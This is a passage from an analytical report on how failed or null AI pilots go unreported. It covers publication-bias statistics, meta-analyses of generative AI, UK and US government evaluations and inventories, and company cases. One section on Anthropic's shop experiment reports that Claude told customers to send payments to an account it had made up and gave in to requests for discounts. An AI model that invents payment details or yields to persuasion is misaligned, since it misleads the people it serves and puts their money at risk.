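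DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journals' average effect (8.7 percentage points) and the units' (1.4) to selective publication. That share depends on the statistical model, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size. In the 2020 version of their paper, they estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being published, with an equally large standard error. Correcting for this lowered the academic average to 3.2 points, with an error range that included 1.4, so selective publication could account for the entire gap.

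Few of the nudge units' trials reached academic readers, but most of the unpublished ones were not failures. The average gain of 1.4 percentage points was an 8% increase over what people did without the nudge, and a better-worded letter costs almost nothing extra to send. Most trials went unpublished largely because the units didn't run them for publication. Many successful AI pilots probably stay private for the same reason.

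Of the 126 trials, 16 became academic papers, and DellaVigna and Linos found that significant results were over-represented among them. This selection distorted the published average only a little, because the typical nudge reached about 10,000 people, and with groups that large even a lucky or unlucky result is close to the true effect. Results from an AI pilot with 20 or 200 users vary far more by chance, so the same degree of selection would inflate the published average much more.

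The comparison is also flattering to companies because the units opened their complete records to outsiders. Without those records, DellaVigna and Linos would have had only the 16 papers and no way to know about the other 110 trials.

### What the conflicting findings would mean for AI pilots

These studies seem to conflict on which results go unreported. In the TESS experiments, null results were far less likely than strong ones to be published. In economics, most of the public results are null, and results go unreported for many reasons besides disappointing findings.

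Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Franco and colleagues gave each experiment a single grade, while Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues counted every hypothesis separately. A paper with one significant result and nine null ones is a success by the first method and 90% null by the second. Null results can be common in papers' tables but rare in their abstracts, so readers who see only the abstract may never learn about them. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science journal articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

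A high share of nulls among public results also doesn't rule out selective reporting. Out of every 100 registered hypotheses in economics, about 42 have public results, 27 of them null and 15 significant. If the missing 58 were all null, every significant result would be public but only 32% of the null results would be, as lopsided as the early TESS figures. If 68% of the missing results were null, the same share as among those the researchers later supplied, 45% of significant results and 41% of null results would be public, with hardly any bias. The supplied results are the better guide, but they come from only 27 studies.

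The table applies each pair of rates to the earlier example of 100 AI pilots, 40 of them successful, and treats failures like null results.

| Source of the rates | Failures made public | Successes made public | Apparent success rate (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues, published | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Moniz and colleagues, published | 46% | 75% | 52% |
| Bergman and Chowanajin, written up, test scores | 75% | 87% | 44% |
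| Economics registry, if all missing results are null | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| Economics registry, if missing results resemble the supplied ones | 41% | 45% | 42% |

If AI pilots follow the early TESS pattern, buyers should heavily discount any success rate they read. Collecting more published reports wouldn't help, because those would mostly describe successes too. Buyers would need reports of failed pilots, either from a registry or from people willing to talk.

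If results of every kind go unreported at similar rates, the main effect is that there are fewer reports, which matters most for rare problems. Suppose an AI system causes harm in two of 100 pilots, and 20 of the pilots become public regardless of how they went. There is a 64% chance that neither of the harmful pilots is among the 20.

AI pilots probably suffer from both missing results and selection by result. Most registered health AI studies have no disclosed results within three years, and organisations that don't register their pilots have even less reason to report. The nudge units show that some selection by result can persist even among the few trials that are published. No one has measured how strong that selection is for AI, but Maru and colleagues have identified 251 health AI studies with no disclosed results. Someone could now write to the researchers and ask what they found,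 as Franco and colleagues did.

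## Statistical tests for missing results in research on AI

Researchers without a registry or archive to check can still look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. They usually do this in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so if null results tend to go unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones.

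### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot has one point for each study. The horizontal position shows the study's effect, and the vertical position shows its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result from the true effect. Large studies have small standard errors and sit at the top. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) explains that the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel if nothing is missing and every study measures the same true effect. When small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the funnel loses one of its bottom corners.

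Suppose an AI tool improves people's work by 0.20 standard deviations, and nine teams test it, three at each of three study sizes. At each size, one team's result is exactly right, one is a standard error too low and one is a standard error too high. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

| Standard error | Results | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (large studies) | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
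| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 0.20 (small studies) | 0.00, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the teams publish only significant results, six studies remain. The average effect is 0.20 in the large studies and 0.25 in the medium-sized ones, and the only small study has an effect of 0.40.

Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned this pattern into a regression, which fits a straight line to the studies:

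effect ÷ standard error = a + b × (1 ÷ standard error)

Multiplying both sides by the standard error gives effect = b + a × standard error. Here b is the effect expected from a study so large that its standard error is zero, and a measures how much the effect changes as studies get less precise. If a is zero, small and large studies have the same effect on average. In the example, a is 0 and b is 0.20 with all nine studies, but a is 1.19 and b is 0.14 with only the six published ones. Some researchers use b as a corrected estimate, but here it corrects too much, since 0.14 is below the 0.20 from all nine studies.

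The test also misses the problem in this example. With only six studies, an a of 1.19 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22), even though a third of the studies are missing. Sterne and colleagues advise against using the test on fewer than ten studies, and recommend more when results vary widely. Because the test often misses real asymmetry, Egger and colleagues counted p-values below 0.1, instead of the usual 0.05, as evidence of it. They tried the test on eight medical meta-analyses that could be compared with a later large trial. Four had overstated the benefit, and the test found asymmetry in three of those and in none of the other four.

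### Trim-and-fill and selection models

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing. As *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* describes it, the procedure removes the extreme studies on one side of the funnel that have no counterpart on the other, and recalculates the average. It then puts them back and adds a mirror image of each. In the example, it removes and restores the 0.40 study, then adds an imaginary one at 0.01, close to the unpublished result of 0.00. It misses the other two unpublished results.

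A selection model estimates how likely non-significant results are to be published compared with significant ones. In the example, a small study would find a significant benefit only about 17% of the time. If the literature contained equal numbers of significant and non-significant small studies, non-significant results would have been about a fifth as likely to be published. In practice the true effect is unknown, so the model must estimate it too. The common three-parameter version estimates the average effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and the relative chance of publication.

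The relative chance of publishing significant results versus other results doesn't reveal the size of the file drawer. Publishing 60% of significant results and 20% of the rest produces the same pattern as publishing 6% and 2%. Bergman and Chowanajin could estimate separate rates for their school trials only because they had also found traces of trials that nobody wrote up.

*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applies two further methods. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) runs many models of publication bias and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The other calculates a worst case by discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. If that average still shows a benefit, a preference for publishing significant results is unlikely to have created it.

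### Meta-analyses of collaboration, programming and education

The largest set of studies comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured augmentation, which is how much better people did with AI than without it, and synergy, which is how much better people with AI did than the stronger of the two alone. Augmentation was positive, but synergy was negative on average.

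*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covered 23 studies of programming. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 133 studies of students using AI systems such as ChatGPT. All three groups used both Egger's test and trim-and-fill. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

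| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Results combined | Average effect | p-value in Egger's test | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Augmentation | 1,955 | 0.53 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Synergy | 171 | −0.35 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Maier and colleagues | Programmers' productivity | 16 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Maier and colleagues | Programming students' exam results | 11 | 0.14 | 0.585 | 0 |
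| Huang and colleagues | Knowledge and skills | 123 | 0.75 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Motivation and independence | 54 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Communication and collaboration | 11 | 0.75 | 0.804 | 0 |

Egger's test is significant for four of the seven outcomes. Two of the other three have only 11 results each, so the test could easily have missed a real asymmetry.

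The third analysis, of synergy, gave a p-value of 0.098, which is not significant by the usual standard but would narrowly have counted as asymmetry in Egger and colleagues' original paper. It included only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, which made asymmetry harder to detect. The way researchers calculate synergy could also hide asymmetry. They compare the combination with whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, and in a small experiment the higher score is more likely to be partly luck. This makes synergy look worse in small studies, which could offset publication bias in the other direction.

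Missing small studies can distort the average more when results vary as widely as they do in this research, because the standard method then gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones. In the nine-team example, the six published studies average 0.21 if more precise studies count for more, but 0.25 if all count equally.

### Corrected estimates in education

Education has the most evidence on how much correcting for publication bias changes the result. In 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a widely cited meta-analysis of 51 studies, which found that ChatGPT improved students' performance by 0.867 standard deviations. František Bartoš and two colleagues reanalysed the data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025). After they adjusted for this bias, the estimated effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared.

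The reanalysis came out six days after the original but attracted much less attention, according to *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026). The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". That wording doesn't show whether publication bias contributed to the decision.

Bartoš and other colleagues later combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias, and correcting for it cut the average effect to 0.196 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of its original size. The effect expected in a new study ranged from −1.5 to 1.9, so even a correct average would be a poor guide to the effect in a particular school.

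*LLAMA LIMA*, which its researchers update every two months, reports a different result for mathematics. Across 37 studies, generative AI improved learning by 0.52 standard deviations, and correcting for publication bias with RoBMA lowered this only to 0.50. The data were about 2.8 times as likely without publication bias as with it, leaving a 27% probability of bias. The 95% interval for the corrected effect also began at zero. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the subject or from their inclusion rules, which excluded studies with implausible data or non-existent references when the studies' authors did not answer questions. However, 37 studies provide much less information than 1,840 results.

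Some researchers still use the fail-safe N to dismiss signs of bias, despite Scargle's objection to it. Huang and colleagues calculated a fail-safe N of 4,583 for knowledge and skills, far above their threshold of 625, and concluded that the asymmetry did not threaten their result. Ben Williamson reports in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that Patrick O'Neill audited 14 meta-analyses of AI in education and found that none had assessed publication bias sufficiently.

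### Why the tests disagree

Trim-and-fill added no studies for any of the seven outcomes, including the four where Egger's test was significant. Maier and colleagues took this as a sign that the asymmetry in productivity studies did not come from suppressed null results. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote that the absence of added studies cannot fully resolve the concern. Their more cautious reading is better supported, because trim-and-fill and Egger's test respond to different features of the data.

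Egger's test uses the relationship between effect and precision across all the studies, so a modest asymmetry can be statistically significant. Trim-and-fill mostly depends on whether the studies furthest from the average fall on one side. Suppose someone in the nine-team example also published a small study with an effect of −0.20. That study would be further from the average than any other, so one common version of trim-and-fill would add nothing, even though the original three would still be missing. When the true effects of AI vary widely, extreme results on both sides are likely.

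The two common versions of trim-and-fill can also give different estimates of how many studies are missing. In *Effects of psychosocial support interventions on survival*, a medical meta-analysis, one version estimated one missing study and the other four. On a second set of results from the same meta-analysis, the estimates were eight and none.

### Other reasons for larger effects in small studies

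Small studies can show larger effects even when every study is public. Sterne and colleagues point out that small studies are often less rigorous, and that people may carry out a treatment more thoroughly on a small scale. A pilot with 15 keen volunteers and a trainer in the room may produce a real benefit that disappears when 2,000 employees get only a login and a training video.

In studies of programming, Maier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If the laboratory experiments were also less precise, this difference alone could produce the asymmetry in the funnel plot. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for motivation and independence, with an average effect of 1.04 in studies of up to 50 students and 0.47 in studies of more than 100. Smaller classes may allow more guidance, or disappointing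 small studies may have gone unpublished, and a funnel plot can't distinguish between these explanations.

The formula for the standard error can also create asymmetry. These meta-analyses measure effects in standard deviations, and the usual formula gives larger effects larger standard errors. With 20 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.32 for an effect of zero and about 0.36 for an effect of 1.5. Cígler (2026), in *No evidence for reversed publication bias in research on intelligence*, attributes an apparent bias in studies of intelligence and school grades to a related problem.

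Corrections for missing results can mislead when researchers' choices of method make a result look more precise than it is. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues found that this undermines corrections based on the funnel plot, and that selection models don't solve the problem. Sometimes a plain average of the published results was more accurate. The same problem could affect studies that compare existing software projects with and without AI, because researchers can choose the comparison in many ways.

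### Pilots that would never become papers

All these methods look for gaps among the kinds of studies that researchers write up. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments and excludes preprints, working papers and technical reports, so it would omit an internal company pilot even if the company put the report online. Maier and colleagues accepted preprints, but only three of their 14 productivity studies took place in companies. Unpublished company pilots do not affect any p-value in the table, however many there are.

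The tests could miss selective publication by companies even if the successful pilots did become papers. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 pilots raised output by 10% and 60 changed nothing. If each pilot was large enough to measure its effect precisely, and organisations published only the successes, the 40 published results would form a symmetrical funnel around 10%, even though the true average was 4%. Egger's test would probably show no asymmetry, and the published results would give a selection model no basis for inferring that non-significant ones were missing. DellaVigna and Linos could check published nudge trials against two units' complete records, but nobody has a comparable set of records for AI pilots.

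Many company reports also lack the numbers these tests require. Maier and colleagues excluded 29 reports because they gave too little statistical information. They emailed the authors when a study was otherwise suitable, but nobody supplied the figures they needed. A vendor's case study that gives a percentage of time saved, but not the number of users or how much their results varied, can't be placed on a funnel plot.

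## Government records of discontinued AI projects

Pilots that never become research papers are easier to trace when a government runs them, because public bodies must account for how they spend public money. Companies that drop pilots seldom face the same scrutiny. In some countries, government agencies must publish inventories of the AI systems they use. Anyone can ask for documents under freedom of information laws, members of parliament can question ministers, and auditors can read contracts and interview staff.

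The records still have gaps. An inventory may show that a project ended but not why. A freedom of information request can uncover an evaluation that officials never meant to publish, but someone has to suspect the evaluation exists before requesting it.

### Three evaluations of Microsoft Copilot in Britain

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in twelve British public bodies from 30 September to 31 December 2024, and 20,000 staff received licences. Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts text and summarises documents and meetings in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

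The first results came out in June 2025, when the Government Digital Service (GDS) report *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes per user per day. Nobody timed the users, who instead estimated their savings near the end of the trial by choosing one of several ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. GDS then averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

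Only 7,115 people answered the survey, about 36% of those with licences, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of the respondents, 2% had not used it at all, whereas usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes. GDS cautioned that the savings were self-reported. The government was less careful in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025) on the same day, praising the trial's "robust methodology".

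The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 licences in the same cross-government trial (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For DBT's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), licence holders kept a diary for one week. They recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as lost if licence holders didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

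DBT found small time savings on most kinds of task and losses on a few, such as scheduling and making images. It found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive. That is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same, because the evaluation could easily have missed a modest improvement. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and the evaluators interviewed just six colleagues without licences and watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The result also does not contradict the 26-minute saving, since people can save time on emails without the department getting more done.

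The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the welfare system, made the most careful comparison. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for differences in people's jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work before the trial. DWP also tested Copilot only on head-office staff, so the seven-minute gap between its estimate and GDS's may have several causes.

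| Evaluation | Published | Time since the trial ended | Licences | Non-users compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | June 2025 | 5 months | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | August 2025 | 8 months | 1,000 | 6 interviewed, 5 observed | Small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | January 2026 | 10 months | 3,549 | 2,535 surveyed | 19 minutes saved a day |

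The highest figure was published first, and for almost three months it was the only one of the three that the public could read. This doesn't show that officials held back bad news, since DWP's favourable evaluation took the longest and a survey of non-users takes time to run and analyse.

The unpublished evaluations may matter more than the published ones. When DWP reviewed earlier government evaluations in January 2026, it named only those by GDS and DBT. If that list was complete, which DWP didn't claim, ten of the twelve participants had published no evaluation of their own a year after the trial: HM Revenue & Customs, the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice, the Foreign Office, the energy, environment and science departments, the Welsh Government, the Office for National Statistics and Companies House. The science department is a partial exception because GDS belongs to it.

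Data from these organisations went into the cross-government average, so their results are not entirely missing. But GDS broke down the time savings by task, profession and grade, not by organisation, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot helped at the Home Office. GDS also says that some departments collected and analysed further data, and that earlier trials in these organisations had used up to 300 licences. Any unpublished reports on that work are part of the file drawer problem, and departments that can't read them may repeat the same tests.

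### British projects that closed quietly

In January 2025 the *Guardian* revealed, through freedom of information requests, that DWP had dropped at least six AI prototypes. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) describes two that the department had publicly presented as examples of AI's potential only two months earlier. One, called Aigent, summarised evidence for decision letters about a disability benefit. The other, A-cubed, gave jobcentre staff quick access to advice on helping people towards work.

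A government spokesperson replied that such projects are deliberately short, that not all of them are meant to last, and that officials can use what they learn in future. This is a fair defence of stopping a prototype but a weaker one of not announcing the closure, since other organisations can't use lessons they never see. The reply doesn't show whether the tools performed badly, so they count as failed pilots only in the sense that DWP dropped them before wider use.

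A third project, Whitemail, stayed in use. It scans letters from benefit claimants to pick out vulnerable people for faster help. An internal assessment concluded that the claimants "do not need to know about their involvement". Claimants who don't know about a tool can't report its mistakes, which removes one of the ways harm usually becomes public.

Britain also has a public collection of algorithmic transparency records. Central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. This rule generally doesn't cover office assistants such as Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions refused a request to list the AI tools it planned to add to the collection, citing an exemption for information that a public body intends to publish later.

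The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, rejected that argument. Its decision of 24 September 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, gave DWP 30 days to disclose its list, apart from entries already public. Such a list could work as a small trial registry, because it would reveal any tool that DWP dropped before publishing a record.

Some closures become public because ministers report to parliament. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) covers a letter in which Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee that the science department had closed four tools from Humphrey, a set of AI tools launched in January 2025. Redbox helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings, Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Caddy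 assisted advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard supported pharmacists.

Murray wrote that the pilots had "successfully showed how AI can improve workplace efficiency" and that newer, widely available products had superseded "several" of them. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the others closed, and readers can't tell whether a given tool worked and became obsolete or was hardly used. Murray said the department was sharing its findings through the government's AI Knowledge Hub website. Outsiders could check the claim of success if those findings included figures on use, errors and time saved for each tool.

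### Retired projects in the US federal inventory

The United States has a much larger official list. Most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI "use cases", meaning specific tasks for which they are planning, testing or using AI. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to contribute, and other agencies can leave out basic research.

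Roughly 9% of the entries in the 2025 inventory, or about 325 projects, are retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That percentage understates how often projects end. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that appeared in the agency's previous inventory and has since stopped, so the rate should be measured against the 2024 list. About 15% of the 2,133 entries in the final version of that list had ended a year later. The rate was higher at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* counted 72 retired uses out of 227 on the department's 2024 list, or almost a third.

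Neither rate is a failure rate for pilots, because the retired uses may include systems that worked and plans that nobody tried. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) shows that only about half of all entries for 2025 had reached the pilot stage or full use.

Agencies don't have to give a reason for retiring an AI system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules, asks them for a system's expected benefits but not whether the benefits appeared. VA retired MARS, a tool for sorting reports of computer problems to find those that might endanger patients. The 2024 inventory shows that VA had only begun the project. The inventory has no field for whether MARS missed dangerous reports, cost too much or was never built, which a hospital considering a similar tool would want to know.

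OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry from their AI inventories merely to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. But an agency has to list a retired use in only one inventory after the use ends, and can omit it from later ones. Anyone looking for old failures has to search earlier inventories.

A short pilot that an agency starts in February and drops in August can miss both that year's inventory and the one before. It wouldn't qualify as retired, because no earlier inventory included it. Some pilots are even shorter, such as the British Copilot trial, which lasted three months. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents and summarising meetings. If one office dropped its meeting software while others kept theirs, the agency's entry could stay the same.

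Matching entries between years is difficult too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that some agencies don't give their uses lasting identifiers, and that the combined lists for 2023 and 2024 omit identifiers altogether. Using agency and name, Brookings could match a little over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. Agencies may have renamed many of the others, but they could also have ended some without marking them as retired.

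News reports put the growth of the federal AI inventory in 2025 at either 105% or about 70%, because they started from different versions of the 2024 list. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the first version's total of 1,757, which FedScoop reported as covering 37 agencies. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* cited the total from a later version, which had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 2025 total of 3,611 is 69% higher than that.

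The lower figure is better, but it also overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the main change was in reporting, because NASA had begun to include research and development projects. Without NASA, the increase was about 51%.

### Gaps that auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found these inventories incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given full information on every use. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. Reporting has grown since then, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 still lacked some required information about managing risks.

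Public inventories can omit an entire set of dropped projects, as the Small Business Administration's did. A 2020 executive order called for these inventories, but the agency didn't publish its first until March 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* draws on an internal agency list from 2024 with 21 AI uses. By March 2025, the agency had shut down, paused, or never deployed each of them. The published inventory listed seven projects, all newer.

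Officials couldn't explain why the 2024 list had stayed private. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented their decisions. The agency had also failed to report a system it adopted in 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans, because officials had not asked about AI outside the technology office. It later discontinued that system as well. None of these projects met OMB's definition of a retired use, since none had appeared in a public inventory.

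Agencies can legally leave some AI uses out of public records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US tax agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Tax officials have good reason not to tell fraudsters how they detect fraud, but the public probably wouldn't notice if one of these unpublished systems failed.

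Auditors can also find out why a project ended. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes software that VA tested to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. VA retired it in January 2023 without putting it into regular use, because officials judged that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. VA staff recorded no lessons from this failed pilot, although its result was clear and useful and VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention under way.

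The same auditors found a similar loss at the federal disaster agency. Staff there noticed that software for assessing storm damage from aerial images couldn't reliably distinguish types of home. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem, and the agency kept using the vendor for another year. Colleagues who used the same contract after a different disaster might have had to discover the weakness themselves. Officials at four agencies told GAO they didn't systematically record such lessons because no policy required it. All four agencies agreed to change this.

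### Cancelled systems that outsiders found

Without a complete official list, researchers can search for cancelled projects themselves. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The team, from the British research group Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites.

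Governments cancelled only nine of the 61 systems after a pilot or test. Another 31 had gone into use, three were still in development, and 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have tried. Redden and colleagues found nine cancelled pilots across all these countries, whereas the VA alone retired eight times that many AI projects in a single year. The two counts cover different kinds of system and different stages, but the contrast suggests that searches like theirs find only a small part of what governments drop.

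They also tend to find projects that caused a dispute. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18. Across all 61 cases, doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31, protest or criticism from civil society in 26, and legal action in 19 (many cases had more than one cause). These figures cover only cancellations that became public, and doubts about effectiveness could be much more common among the rest.

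Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and part of their aim was to see what an outsider could easily find. Even for the 12 cases they studied in depth, they sometimes struggled to find anyone willing to be interviewed and had to rely on published material.

### Two failed trials with detailed public results

A parliamentary inquiry can add a lot to a bare record of cancellation, as a trial for Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), shows. In the trial, run in early 2024, Amazon's cloud computing division tested whether AI could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff and the AI model Llama 2 summarised the same five documents. Assessors then scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. The human summaries received 81% of the available points and the AI summaries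 47%.

The assessors thought the AI summaries could create extra work because staff would have to check them against the originals. The result became public later that year, when ASIC gave the report to a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI. The test was small, allowed little time for improvement, and used only Llama 2, which is now long out of date, so the result is poor evidence about current systems. But the method is simple, and ASIC disclosed enough about it for another agency to repeat the test with a newer model.

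Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications needed closer investigation. To try to make it fair, its developers left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. When the first version still wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, they reweighted the training data to correct this. The city then tested the system on real applications for about three months in 2023.

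In the live pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not reduce the number of people investigated and was little better than caseworkers at spotting errors. The city ended the project in November 2023. Officials later gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

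The reporters published their findings in 2025. Other cities could learn from the findings that a correction which worked on past cases had failed on new ones, and plan their own tests accordingly. An entry marked "retired" would have shown only that Amsterdam had stopped the project.

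## Failed projects at companies, hospitals and AI developers

Amsterdam's officials let reporters examine a failed system. Companies seldom have to give outsiders this kind of access, so most public knowledge of their failures comes from individual cases. Some were reported by the organisation itself and others by an auditor, a researcher or a reporter, and the information made public depended a lot on who reported the case.

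### Anthropic's shop

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic published the results on 27 June as *Project Vend* (2025). The trial was under way on 31 March, so it must have ended two to three months before publication.

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack, a messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, filled the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claude.

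The shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply when Claude bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It had started stocking the cubes after an employee's light-hearted request for one made of tungsten. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only noted the request. It gave discounts to people who argued for them, and it resumed offering discount codes within days of announcing their end. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

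Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. It attributed many of the mistakes to poor tools and instructions, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes the shop after the company switched to newer models, supplied better tools and added a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop then had few loss-making weeks. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thought the shop might have begun to make money despite the chief executive.

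Nobody can say which change helped most, because Anthropic made many over the same months, with no clean break between the two phases. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the test easier. But when Anthropic put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The *Journal* put the loss at more than $1,000. Anthropic published its own results mostly as charts.

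The most unusual part of Anthropic's account is the near misses. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claude also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, but neither plan went ahead.

Anthropic risked little by publishing because the sums were small, the customers were its own staff, and it could present the failure as a sign that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". A bank whose AI agent had sent customers' payments to the wrong account would risk much more by publishing a similar report.

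### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published detailed figures when its AI project was going well. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the average customer got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11.

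In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It gave no figures comparable to those from its AI assistant's first month, so outsiders couldn't tell whether satisfaction had since dropped or whether the earlier average had hidden poor service in difficult cases.

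Klarna kept using its AI assistant, although many news reports treated the company as having given up on AI. Later in 2025, Klarna said the assistant's output was equivalent to that of 853 agents. The case is good evidence that a company can announce a success after one month and qualify it 15 months later, but not that AI customer service fails.

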